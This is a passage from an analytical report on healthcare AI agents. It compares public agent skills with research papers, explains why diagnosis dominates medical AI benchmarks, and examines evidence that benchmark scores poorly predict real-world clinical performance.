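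A larger model, GPT-5.4, then read the full instructions of each skill and assigned it one main function and up to two others. Xu and colleagues compared the results with the functions of healthcare agent papers, using the labels from their earlier survey. "No category" means the labeling scheme lacked that function, so it does not mean zero.

| Function | Skills | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 22.4% | 40.0% |
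| Workflow automation | 33.2% | 37.2% |
| Health education | 30.3% | 13.1% |
| Documentation | 19.0% | 14.6% |
| Treatment planning | 15.1% | 11.8% |
| Patient monitoring | 26.9% | No category |
| Research support | 28.9% | No category |
| Mental health | 9.0% | No category |
| Health commerce | 6.6% | No category |
| Consultation | No category | 34.4% |
| Simulation | No category | 12.3% |
| Report generation | No category | 10.5% |
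| Triage | No category | 5.9% |

The percentages of papers can't be based on exactly the 223 studies in the published survey. Diagnosis is listed at 40.0%, which would be 89.2 papers, and 89 papers would be 39.9%. The researchers keep updating their online list, so they may have used a later version.

Xu and colleagues conclude that public skills emphasize workflow automation and monitoring, while research prioritizes diagnosis and treatment. The diagnosis figures clearly support this, but several others don't. Workflow automation is slightly more common in papers, and treatment planning is slightly more common in skills, which is the opposite of what the conclusion suggests. Workflow automation is the most common category among skills only because diagnosis is so much rarer there than in papers.

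Monitoring doesn't support the conclusion either. It appears in more than a quarter of skills, but this table can't show whether it is rare in papers, because the paper labels didn't include it. Some of the agent papers are certainly about monitoring, since the survey describes agents that analyze data from wearables and watch for signs of suicide risk. The labelers would have had to put such papers under another label.

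### The five functions both sides share

Five functions appear in the data for both skills and papers: diagnosis, workflow automation, health education, documentation and treatment planning. Comparing only these avoids treating a missing category as zero. Each skill or paper can have several labels, so the five percentages add up to 120.0% for skills and 116.7% for papers and need rescaling before they are compared. Dividing each percentage by its column's total gives its share of all labels in the five categories. For diagnosis, that is 22.4 ÷ 120.0 = 18.7% for skills and 40.0 ÷ 116.7 = 34.3% for papers.

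| Function | Skills, rescaled | Papers, rescaled | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 18.7% | 34.3% | −15.6 |
| Workflow automation | 27.7% | 31.9% | −4.2 |
| Treatment planning | 12.6% | 10.1% | +2.5 |
| Documentation | 15.8% | 12.5% | +3.3 |
| Health education | 25.3% | 11.2% | +14.0 |

One number can sum up the mismatch. If sᵢ is the share of function i among skills and pᵢ is its share among papers, the number is

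D = ½ × Σ |sᵢ − pᵢ|

D is the share of labels that would have to move to a different function to make the columns for papers and skills equal. It would be 0% if the columns were identical and 100% if they had nothing in common. The absolute differences add up to about 39.6 points, and D is half of that, or about 20%.

The mismatch between research and tools is moderate, at 20%. Most of it arises because researchers focus more on diagnosis and developers focus more on health education. Documentation contributes little, and workflow automation is more common in research than in the tools. This is unexpected if one assumes that developers focus on paperwork.

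### How much depends on the labels

Small changes to the labels can reverse some of these results. Report generation is a separate category for papers, at 10.5%, but not for skills. In their survey, Xu and colleagues discuss documentation and reporting under one heading, which includes doctors' notes and radiology and pathology reports. Counting a radiology report as documentation would be reasonable, since it is part of the clinical record.

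The effect of combining the two categories depends on how many papers already have both labels, which the published table doesn't show. The combined share of papers stays at 14.6% if all the report-generation papers are also labeled as documentation and rises to 25.1% if none are, compared with 19.0% for skills. It exceeds the share for skills once a little over two-fifths of the report-generation papers lack the documentation label. With no overlap, the overall mismatch would fall only from about 20% to 18%. So the comparison isn't good evidence that developers of skills work on documentation more than researchers do.

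The consultation label is a bigger problem because 34.4% of papers have it. A "consultation" could be a group of simulated specialists discussing a case, which is close to diagnosis, or an agent giving a patient advice, which is close to education. Education would be as common in papers as in skills if half of the consultation papers belonged under health education and didn't already have that label, but this seems unlikely because so many agent papers simulate doctors conferring. If most of the consultation papers belonged under diagnosis, the diagnosis gap would be far wider than in the table.

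"Workflow automation" means different things for skills and papers. For skills, the underlying label is "administrative workflow". In the survey of papers, the section on workflow automation covers searching patient databases, applying decision rules in emergency care, planning radiotherapy and assisting during surgery, while a separate section on hospital administration covers scheduling, billing codes and compliance. The 37.2% therefore doesn't show that more than a third of agent research is about administration. Ferreira and Rosa's 5% may be closer to the true share, although they looked at LLM studies in general.

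The term "monitoring" can also mislead, because it covers different kinds of tools. In hospitals, monitoring tools mostly predict which patients are at risk. On ClawHub, only nine of the 557 skills take physiological signals, such as heart rhythms, as their main input, and 44 mainly take lab values. The most common main inputs are structured forms (143 skills) and typed conversation (115). A typical monitoring skill is therefore more likely to collect log entries from someone with a chronic illness than to read data from a bedside monitor. A thorough test of such skills would be useful to the people who install them, but it would provide little information about how well a hospital's sepsis alert works.

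### Who wrote the skills, and who installed them

A skill can be published without being deployed. The three most popular healthcare skills had 230, 195 and 187 installs, while the top three on the whole platform had between 4,100 and 6,100. Install counts can also overstate use, because many people may have tried a skill only once. The surveys of hospitals and doctors, despite their problems, are much better evidence of use.

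The products on ClawHub also reflect its users, who run personal AI agents. As Xu and colleagues point out, a health guide or symptom log is easier to package for these users than a procedure that has to connect to a hospital's systems. A company that sells an ambient scribe to hospitals would have little reason to publish it on ClawHub. This would help explain why documentation, at 19.0% of skills, ranks so much lower there than in American hospitals.

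The 557 skills have only 233 authors, so they also aren't 557 independent decisions about what to build. Five authors wrote a third of the skills, and one person wrote 80. If all 80 were about health education, that person would account for almost half of the skills in that category.

The study doesn't break down functions by author, but it is possible to calculate how much the prolific authors could matter at most. Even if none of the top five authors' skills involved diagnosis, leaving them out would raise its share of skills from 22.4% to about 33.5%, still below the 40.0% for papers. The result for health education is less secure. Leaving out the most prolific author could lower its share from 30.3% to 18.7% at worst, still above the 13.1% for papers, but leaving out all five could erase the lead. For documentation, leaving out one author could be enough to reverse the result.

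Some of the difference may also come from how the papers and skills were labeled, since people labeled the papers and a language model, GPT-5.4, labeled the skills. The researchers reviewed a sample of skills by hand to design the categories, but they don't report how often GPT-5.4's final labels matched a person's. The model also labeled the skills using only the developers' own text.

Given these limits, diagnosis fairly clearly takes up a larger share of agent research than of public skills, and health education probably takes up a smaller share. The comparison doesn't establish that papers neglect documentation, administration or monitoring relative to what developers publish. Any claim that research neglects those areas has to rest on other evidence, such as the very small numbers in the *JAMA* review.

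### Autonomy and clinical impact

GPT-5.4 also produced the ratings of autonomy and clinical impact mentioned earlier. This is the full grid, with autonomy rising from left to right:

| Impact on health decisions | Passive tool | Active assistant | Delegated executor | Supervised actor | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives them | 0 | 23 | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Influences them | 2 | 80 | 110 | 59 | 0 |
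| Informs them | 15 | 17 | 27 | 7 | 0 |
| None | 21 | 47 | 87 | 29 | 0 |

The top two rows contain 307 skills, or 55% of the total. Many of these are delegated executors, which complete a limited digital task, such as producing a summary or an assessment, without acting on the outside world. Their output can still influence what a patient or doctor decides.

Autonomy is not a good guide to clinical impact. The share of skills in the top two levels of impact jumps from 5% for passive tools, the least autonomous type, to 62% for active assistants, but shows no clear trend as autonomy increases further, with 53% for delegated executors and 66% for supervised actors. So a regulator or hospital that checked only the most autonomous skills would miss most of those that affect decisions. Xu and colleagues write that delegated executors are the most common type at every level of impact, but in their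 grid, active assistants slightly outnumber them among the skills that drive decisions.

The only autonomous agent is an emergency guardian. It is designed for situations in which the user may be unable to respond, and it can take rescue steps the user approved in advance, such as recording, broadcasting the user's location, alerting contacts and calling for help. A false alarm could send an ambulance to a sleeping user, and a missed emergency could be fatal. Testing the agent on medical questions would reveal little about either error.

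The "none" row may be too large. In the survey, Xu and colleagues put administrative agents in the lowest of four risk tiers because their errors mainly cause problems with workflow, privacy, compliance or logistics. But a mistake in a request to an insurer can delay a scan, as the prior authorization example showed. If GPT-5.4 applied similar reasoning to the skills, some of the 184 in the "none" row may affect patients.

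### What the platform checks and what the skills disclose

Xu and colleagues also had the model rate each skill's general technical risk, meaning the damage it could do by accessing data or changing a computer system. It rated 177 skills as safe, 103 as privacy risks, 269 as moderate risks and eight as critical. The study doesn't show how these ratings relate to clinical impact, but since only eight skills were critical, at least 299 of the 307 that influence or drive decisions must have been rated below critical. A skill may be able to give bad advice about medicines without any special access to a computer.

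ClawHub's own checks focus on the technical side too. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), a study of software engineering skills, describes them. The platform scans for malware and uses a tool from the chipmaker NVIDIA to look for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and data leaks. A language model then checks five other things:

- whether the skill's abilities match its stated purpose
- how far its instructions reach
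- how it installs itself
- which passwords or keys it needs
- what lasting access it gets

These checks are sensible for software that runs on someone's computer, but none of them covers whether the medical content is right, or whether the skill suits a child, a pregnant woman or someone with kidney disease. A healthcare skill that recommends a dangerous dose could pass them all.

Developers could make up for some of this by stating what a skill is not for, but only 163 of the 557 skills include any disclaimer or statement of scope. At least 144 of the skills that influence or drive decisions have neither, even if all 163 are in that group. The true number is probably higher, since some disclaimers must belong to less consequential skills.

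Missing limits are a particular problem for skills because an agent can load one whenever a request seems to match its description. For example, an agent may apply instructions written for adults with mild high blood pressure to a pregnant woman whose reading is dangerously high. Unless the skill states its limits, it gives the agent little reason to stop or refer her to a doctor.

A disclaimer alone offers little protection. Xu and colleagues found that existing disclaimers often leave users to verify the output, and the largest group of intended users is patients and other consumers, who are usually the least able to do so. Xu and colleagues recommend attaching more useful information to each skill, including its intended use, version history, source and whether an expert has reviewed it. Those details would also help anyone testing a skill decide which patients and setting the test should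 cover.

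## Why diagnosis is easier to benchmark than other clinical work

Xu and colleagues explain the large share of diagnosis in agent research as "likely reflecting established evaluation settings". In other words, researchers may study diagnosis so much partly because tests for it already exist. The skills study did not test this explanation, and several others fit the same percentages.

### From a ready-made case to a published paper

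A test question on diagnosis needs a written case and an answer that experts accept. Medical exams and case reports in journals supply thousands of both, so a researcher can download a set and quickly score a model on it. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Science News that exams are the "lowest hanging fruit" for this reason (*Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*).

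The score also makes a paper easier to write and review. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) breaks this kind of benchmark into a prediction target, a standard dataset, a metric and a public leaderboard. With these, a team can show in one line of a table that its model beats earlier ones, and a reviewer can judge that line without knowing how a hospital works. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) describes high scores as a form of scientific capital, which researchers seek because others rank their work by it. A high score on a test that nobody else uses brings much less of this capital, so each team that reports a result on a popular test gives the next team another reason to pick it.

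Administrative tasks are harder to benchmark than diagnosis. Hospital record systems and insurers' websites are closed products, so testers have to build copies of them. HealthAdminBench uses such copies. Rules also differ between insurers. A request for a scan succeeds only if the insurer approves it, which may take weeks, so testers have to score something they can check immediately, such as whether the agent attached the right documents.

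Other functions have similar problems. Two good doctors will write different notes about the same visit, and a leaflet that one patient understands may confuse another. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about workflow skills, whose value depends on what happens afterwards as well as on whether the output is correct. But they also suggest that developers like workflow skills partly because evaluators can check the process. These points are compatible because it is easier to check that an agent followed the steps than that the steps helped anyone.

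Testers can also create an answer key for clerical work. Eight *HealthAgentBench* tasks score agents on whether they find errors planted in hospital records, such as physiologically impossible values and conflicting demographic details. The best agent passed four of the eight. Designing these tasks took some ingenuity, but it didn't require copying an insurer's website or waiting for weeks.

### A century-old supply of cases

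The *New England Journal of Medicine* has published case conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital since 1923. In each one, an expert physician receives a patient's history and early test results, argues towards a diagnosis in front of colleagues, and then learns the answer, usually from pathology. The conferences are meant to teach doctors, but they also work very well as test questions because each case comes with an answer to check against.

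Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh used these cases to test INTERNIST-1, a program they built in the 1970s to diagnose disease across all of internal medicine. It covered more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, such as symptoms and lab results. For each patient, the program gave every candidate disease points for the findings it explained and subtracted points for findings it left unexplained and for expected findings that were absent. Scoring diseases this way requires cases with many recorded findings.

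*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test of the program on 19 published case conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital. Miller and colleagues chose these cases because they were difficult and detailed enough for a computer to analyze. The program did about as well as the hospital's clinicians and worse than the experts who discussed the cases. Miller and colleagues also wrote that nobody should use such conferences to validate a program for clinical use.

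Researchers kept using hard written cases and made them better for comparing programs. *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) tested four commercial programs on 105 difficult cases written by ten expert clinicians. MedQA later used multiple-choice questions, so a computer can grade thousands of answers without a clinician and score medical knowledge as a percentage.

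Researchers returned to the journal's conferences to test language models. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) started with 326 of them and dropped 23 because they were mainly about managing an illness, not identifying it. That makes sense for a study of diagnosis, but it also shows how easily tests built from diagnostic puzzles leave out other clinical work. *AI Consilium* (2026) also uses 300 of the conferences, and warns that they favor unusual and difficult cases and that results on them don't describe routine practice. Miller and colleagues gave a similar warning 44 years earlier.

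Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) make the fullest use of published conferences in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*. They criticize earlier studies for scoring little except the final diagnosis, and they turned 7,102 conferences into 47,648 questions across ten tasks, including planning tests, finding the right citation and reading images. But they concede that none of the ten directly tests summarizing or uses the structured data found in an EHR. Published conferences contain no billing codes or thousand-page charts, so questions based on them can't test how well a model works with either.

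HealthBench, from 2025, turned the quality of a written reply into a number. A model reads a conversation with a patient or clinician and writes the next message. For each conversation, physicians wrote a list of criteria and assigned points to each one. A reply to a parent about a baby's fever might earn points for asking the baby's age and lose points for suggesting aspirin. Another language model checks which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the points earned as a share of the points available.

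This design lets researchers score advice that has no single right answer, which exam questions can't do. The physicians' work is expensive, but they do it once and any number of teams can reuse it. However, the conversation is fixed. *HealthAgentBench* points out that this differs from an agent talking to a simulated patient. It differs even more from an exchange with a real parent who misreads the reply.

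### What benchmarks for agents cover

Benchmarks for agents can score actions as well as answers. MedAgentBench puts an agent inside a virtual EHR, where it must retrieve records and place orders. HealthAgentBench gives an agent raw patient data and a computer terminal. Of its 75 tasks, 50 involve reading X-rays, CT scans or MRI scans, or finding tumor tissue on pathology slides. Another 14 involve searching or auditing records, and the other 11 building models that predict clinical events or survival. HealthAgentBench doesn't test whether an agent can complete insurance paperwork, write visit notes or explain anything to a patient.

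Its designers also sorted 16 healthcare agent benchmarks, including their own, by the kind of work each one mainly tests. A benchmark can count in several rows:

| Kind of work | Benchmarks, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 11 |
| Communication and documentation | 8 |
| Research | 6 |
| Treatment | 5 |
| Data management | 5 |
| Specimen assessment | 1 |
| Administration | 1 |

HealthAdminBench is the only benchmark in the administration row. The communication and documentation row has eight, but all of them also test diagnosis, and six use conversations or simulated clinics. It is unclear how many involve writing an official note. Monitoring and patient education have no row, though some benchmarks touch on them. The team selected the 16 benchmarks as related work, without a systematic search, so the exact counts matter less than the contrast between 11 and one.

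The selection rules for HealthAgentBench help explain its contents. Every task needed a clear pass mark and a low chance of success by guessing. The team also converted some tasks from older benchmarks that already had expert labels. For example, a dataset meant for researchers developing prediction models became a test of whether an agent could build one itself. These rules help make a benchmark reliable, but they disadvantage any kind of work that nobody has labeled before.

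The mismatch between benchmarks and clinical work predates AI agents. *Benchmark datasets driving artificial intelligence development fail to capture the needs of medical professionals* (Blagec, Kraiger and colleagues, 2022) catalogued 450 medical language datasets from a literature search that ended in November 2020. It compared the benchmarks among them with doctors' tasks, ranked by how much clinicians wanted each task automated. Ten of the top 15 tasks, including scheduling, entering patient data and processing paperwork, had no benchmark of any kind. Processing medical images ranked last of the 15 but had the most benchmarks, with nine directly relevant ones.

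Only one of the seven administrative jobs on that list, writing reports, had directly relevant benchmarks. There were three, all about describing radiology or pathology images. The team counted only datasets that other researchers could obtain, so the count leaves out private tests inside hospitals and companies, but those couldn't have drawn outside researchers to a topic.

### How strong the causal evidence is

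The catalogue shows that benchmarks were missing where clinicians wanted help, but it doesn't show that their absence kept researchers away. Paullada, Raji and colleagues make a more general argument in *Data and its (dis)contents* (2021), that datasets influence which problems a field pursues. Naming a disease from a written case is a classification problem, and *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) argues that a popular public archive of datasets led to too much work on classification and regression at the expense of other problems.

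Koch and colleagues measured how far machine-learning researchers crowd onto the same datasets. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If dataset i has xᵢ uses, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of uses, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²x̄)

G is 0 when researchers use every dataset equally and approaches 1 when they all use a single one. If a fifth of the datasets got four-fifths of the uses, spread evenly within each group, G would be 0.60. The median across research tasks was 0.60 by 2020, and the trend since 2015 was upward. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

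This is good evidence of crowding, but it concerns how researchers choose datasets within a task such as face recognition, not how they choose between tasks such as diagnosis and billing. Koch and colleagues say their study doesn't cover evidence on whether benchmarks let powerful institutions set the research agenda. The trend towards concentration was also weaker in language research, which includes most research on medical LLMs, and researchers there used more homemade datasets.

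Cancer imaging comes closer to a before-and-after test. In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) tracked the shares of oncology and AI papers that were about lung cancer and breast cancer. Both shares stayed roughly flat in oncology, but in AI the lung cancer share rose from about 2016 while the breast cancer share didn't. Lung datasets were widely available on contest websites such as Kaggle, whereas the researchers knew of only one contest for mammograms. They suspect that Kaggle's lung contests caused part of the rise. The flat trend in oncology makes it less likely that lung cancer had simply become a more popular topic in medicine.

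However, *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images* reports that the biggest contest offered $1 million in prizes and labeled scans from 1,397 patients. It attracted 1,972 teams, of which 394 finished. The data, scoring rule, leaderboard and money arrived together, so we can't tell from the rise which of them mattered. The timing is also a little awkward, because the contest took place in 2017. A researcher who moves from breast scans to lung scans is still working on diagnosis, which is a much smaller change than moving to insurance forms.

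The best causal evidence that easily available data can narrow what scientists explore comes from outside AI. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) examines the tendency to search where it is easiest to look. In a laboratory experiment, showing people the value of one attractive but inferior project made breakthroughs rarer, because more of them left the exploring to others. The team also studied research on the genetic causes of disease. Some human genes have close counterparts in mice, which makes them cheaper to study for reasons unrelated to their importance. Using this difference, the team found that diseases with a promising early target were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases where early attempts had failed. These data were results of past attempts, so it is only a reasonable guess that a scoring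 rule has the same effect.

In the *JAMA* review, studies of patient education were almost as common as studies of diagnosis, even though HealthBench didn't exist yet and patient education had no benchmark as prominent as MedQA. Researchers could type patients' questions into a chatbot and grade the answers themselves. This suggests that having a ready-made benchmark matters less than being able to do the study without a hospital's data or software.

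### Rival explanations

Access to data is the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from benchmarks, since every benchmark comes with data. Visit notes and insurance claims contain real patients' information, which exam questions do not. Blagec and colleagues found that only 28.2% of the datasets in their catalogue were freely public, and they name privacy as one reason for the missing benchmarks. According to *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, which describes a large set of pathology images released for two contests, such contests open research questions to people who would otherwise lack the data. If access is the main limit on research, papers on a clinical function should increase when someone releases suitable records, even without a metric or leaderboard.

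Funding also shapes research partly through benchmarks. According to Koch and colleagues, government funders brought benchmarking into machine learning after the slump of the 1980s because they wanted to know what their grants were buying. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* credits DARPA, the US military's research agency, with the authority and money to make shared tests the norm. A funder interested in hospital administration could presumably make them the norm there too.

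Prestige may also draw researchers to diagnosis, as good tests do. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and Peterson, who argue that when only record accuracy earns high-status publication, the safest choice is "incrementally advancing proven methods". Dr. CaBot, the agent that Buckley and colleagues built, produced the first AI diagnosis to appear in the journal's century-old conference series. There is no comparable honor for an agent that gets a knee scan approved. If prestige is the main cause, diagnosis should keep its lead even after administration has equally good benchmarks.

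Blagec and colleagues found no benchmarks for developing treatment plans, although this was third on the list of jobs clinicians wanted to automate. A bad treatment plan can kill a patient, as a bad diagnosis can, so the finding fits badly with their suggestion that researchers may also prioritize tasks that directly affect treatment because more is at stake. Treatment plans rarely have a single agreed answer, so the lack of benchmarks better supports the theory that ease of scoring matters.

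AI tools for documentation and administration may be tested more than published research suggests. A company that sells an ambient scribe has good reason to test it but little reason to publish the results. Raji wants vendors to disclose how they evaluate their products and hospitals to publish lists of the AI they use. Until they do, nobody can say how much unpublished testing exists, and doctors and patients can't check whether it is any good.

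The difference between papers and skills could also be due to developers' choices. Xu and colleagues note that a skill for diagnosis needs stronger clinical evidence, clearer rules on liability and validated patient data, all of which would discourage a hobbyist. If so, the gap partly reflects developers' caution and is weaker evidence of what attracts researchers.

Researchers could test part of this theory using HealthAdminBench, released in April 2026. They could count papers on agents for insurance paperwork in the two years before and after its release, and compare them with papers on a function that got no new benchmark, perhaps scheduling. A rise only in insurance papers, most of them reporting HealthAdminBench scores, would support the theory. A rise in both would point to general enthusiasm for agents, and a rise that began before April would suggest that the benchmark followed researchers'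 interest rather than creating it. Ruling out the effects of prizes and new data would require repeating the comparison with benchmarks released without them.

The shortage of benchmarks outside diagnosis may shrink without anyone planning it. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found that benchmark papers grew from 10.07% of its sample of AI conference papers in 2022 to 18.16% in partial data for 2025. Blagec and colleagues complained in 2022 that researchers had little incentive to create benchmarks, but that seems much less true now.

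### Whether diagnosis deserves the attention

Diagnosis might still be the right focus for researchers, even if convenient tests draw them to it. A wrong diagnosis can misdirect everything that follows, including the treatment plan, the note and the advice to the patient. Some patients wait years for a diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues gave Dr. CaBot doctors' letters referring 72 patients to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research program for people with unidentified illnesses. The agent's list of possible diagnoses included the specific disease or gene in 46 cases.

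Only 26 of the 72 patients ever got a diagnosis through the network's evaluation, and the agent named it for 13 of them. For the other 46, the agent was scored against the network's leading hypothesis. In 26 cases, the letter didn't mention the diagnosis, and the agent named the specific disease or gene in eight of those. Even eight out of 26 would be valuable for people who have run out of specialists to see, and an agent that fills in forms can't offer them anything similar.

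Diagnosis is also far from solved. In HealthAgentBench, no agent passed more than three of the ten CT tasks or two of the ten MRI tasks. The marking is strict, though, and an agent fails a CT task if it gets any listed abnormality wrong.

In *AI for Healthcare*, Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, says researchers are "fixated on decision support" while clinicians want help with administrative tasks. He doubts that helping doctors read scans will change the healthcare system, and would rather see work that helps patients look after themselves. He thinks benchmarks can screen out very bad systems but not identify good ones.

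The seriousness of diagnostic errors is a strong reason to study diagnosis, but it does little to justify studying it with exam questions and published case conferences. Those start after someone has gathered and selected the facts, and real diagnoses can also go wrong during those steps. Total harm also depends on how often a tool runs and how many of its errors people catch. Suppose an AI scribe omits an allergy from one note in 10,000, and doctors catch half of those omissions. That error rate would look excellent on a leaderboard, but over ten million visits, 500 charts would still be missing an allergy.

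## When a test on one function supports a safety claim about another

Suppose a hospital is considering an assistant that its staff would use for everything from diagnosis to insurance letters. The LLM inside it scored 95% on a set of diagnosis questions, so the managers conclude that it is safe. They may be right, but the conclusion follows from the score only if several other things are also true:

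| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The test measures the ability in its name | The model did well because it could choose from four listed answers |
| Real cases resemble the test's cases | Real charts are long, messy and missing facts |
| People use the tool as the test assumed | A nurse leaves out a symptom or ignores a correct answer |
| The score tracks harm | The few wrong answers are the deadly ones |
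| The other functions are about as safe as diagnosis | The model recognizes diseases well but invents details in notes |
| The remaining harm is tolerable and stays that way | The hospital accepts less risk than the score implies, or its patients change |

If one of these assumptions fails, the assistant may still be safe, but the managers can no longer cite the score as evidence that it is. Most of these assumptions can fail even when staff use the assistant only for diagnosis, so the score is already weak support for a claim about insurance letters.

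### Exam questions and real charts

Alaa and colleagues matched MedQA exam questions to real clinical notes and checked three kinds of validity. Criterion validity is whether scores predict something outside the test, such as accuracy on real patients. Content validity is whether the questions cover the field. The team assessed construct validity by checking whether models ranked in the same order on real cases as on the exam questions.

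For criterion validity, the team calculated

α = P(correct on a real case | correct on the matching exam question)

α is a model's accuracy on the real cases whose exam question it answered correctly. It would be 1 if the exam predicted real performance perfectly, but the highest α for any model was 0.56. GPT-4's α was barely higher than its overall accuracy on real cases. The exam was a little more informative about the other six models, whose α was 3 to 14 percentage points above their overall accuracy. Orpomed, the weakest of the six, got 24% of all real cases right and 38% of those whose exam question it had answered correctly.

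MedQA leans towards diagnosis over treatment, and its cases contain far fewer medical concepts than real notes do. The models also ranked differently on the two, with Llama 3 coming sixth of seven on the exam and first on the real notes. The correlation between the two rankings is about −0.04, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Seven models are too few to show whether the two rankings are related, and GPT-4's unanswered cases may have lowered its rank.

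Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals check public benchmarks against their own records and publish how well each one predicted real performance. The records would never leave the hospital. Their examples concern diagnosis and treatment, but the method would also work for checking whether a benchmark for one function predicts performance on another. A hospital could check, for example, whether models that do well on MedQA also write discharge summaries with fewer errors.

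### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

Even an exam that perfectly matched the chart would leave out the person using the tool. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when that person has no medical training. Raman and colleagues reanalyzed this trial.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action, chosen from a five-point scale that ran from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever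 they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website.

Each participant read up to two scenarios as if the symptoms were their own, then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Each group gave 600 responses. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the LLM users' odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies a success rate of at most about 48%.

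The gap was much smaller for choosing what to do, which matters more for safety. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, and people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. The fall from 95% to 34% was in naming conditions, so it isn't a harm rate. Someone who calls an ambulance for a brain hemorrhage gets the right care even if they think it's a migraine. But all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the scenarios were, which is more dangerous than overestimating.

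Information was lost in both directions between users and models. Bean and colleagues read transcripts of 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Across the trial, the models still brought up a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, so many users saw a right answer and didn't use it. They had little help recognizing it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and the users' final lists were only slightly better, at 38.7%.

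The models themselves caused some of the failures. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Two tests that need no human participants would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues ran the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases the models scored above 80% where real users succeeded less than 20% of the time. They also replaced the participants with an LLM playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores on each scenario had no relation to those of real people for naming conditions, and only a weak one for choosing an action. This is a problem for anyone who wants to make benchmarks realistic without recruiting people, since simulated patients are the obvious way to do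 it.

The participants weren't ill, and they earned £2.25 each. A person in real pain might describe their symptoms more carefully, or might panic. The models also date from 2024.

### Whether newer models change the result

Newer models reason better when tested alone. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study published in April 2026 that gave 21 models 29 standard cases in stages, as a doctor would receive the information. Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group that ran the study, reports overall scores from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4. Models have improved further since then.

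A better model could narrow the gap between the accuracy of its own answers and that of its users' conclusions, especially if it prompts users for symptoms they forgot to mention. But if people keep ignoring it, the gap could widen as the model improves. Bean and colleagues think either is possible, and only a study with real users can show which happens.

Medical training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with an LLM did only slightly better on diagnostic problems than doctors without one, and worse than the LLM alone. Raman and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Jason Abaluck and others, in which health workers used an LLM to help decide which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The workers reconsidered their diagnoses and test orders and liked the LLM-assisted notes, but they didn't get better at testing the patients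 who needed it. A hospital that only asked staff whether they liked the tool would have missed this.

### Task assumptions, outcome assumptions and BenchmarkCards

Raman and colleagues sort the hidden assumptions by the evidence needed to check them. Task assumptions concern the exchange between the user and the model, for example that users write like doctors or ask a single question. A sample of real conversations is enough to check them, and a better benchmark can remove them. Outcome assumptions, which no benchmark can check, concern what happens outside the conversation, for example that people follow the advice or that doctors' approval of a note is a good stand-in for patients' health.

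If R_B is performance on the benchmark and R_D is performance in deployment, Raman and colleagues write the difference as

R_D − R_B = Σₐ Γₐ

where Γₐ is the part due to assumption a. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the three drops described earlier, for patients' wording, conversation and users' final decisions, add up as −12 − 19 − 30 = −61 points. The formula is only an approximation because the size of each part can depend on the order in which researchers drop the assumptions. Its purpose is to show which assumption to test first.

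Raman and colleagues propose making the assumptions explicit with a BenchmarkCard, a short form that a benchmark's designers fill in once. The designers state the intended use, who wrote the examples, whether each example contains all the necessary facts, whether the model gets one message or several, whether its answer counts as the final decision, and what outcome the score measures. A hospital then notes beside each answer whether the same is true on its own wards. When Raman and colleagues filled in a card for Bean and colleagues' scenarios, one of the five assumptions held partially for patients using a chatbot, and the other four did not hold.

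One objection is that clinicians already know what such a card contains. Raman and colleagues reply that clinicians may know that patients write differently from doctors, but not whether this difference matters more than the back-and-forth of a conversation. That is a fair answer, though it is a better argument for measuring the assumptions than for the card. They also concede that nobody has yet shown that BenchmarkCards change what hospitals deploy.

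The card is less useful when a test of one function is used to support a claim about another. Its first line states the intended use, so a hospital relying on a diagnosis benchmark to approve a scribe would see the mismatch there. But Raman and colleagues don't class that line as an assumption, and they treat the function as fixed in all four assumptions they analyze, so the card wouldn't show the hospital how much the mismatch matters.

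### How much harm the untested functions could add

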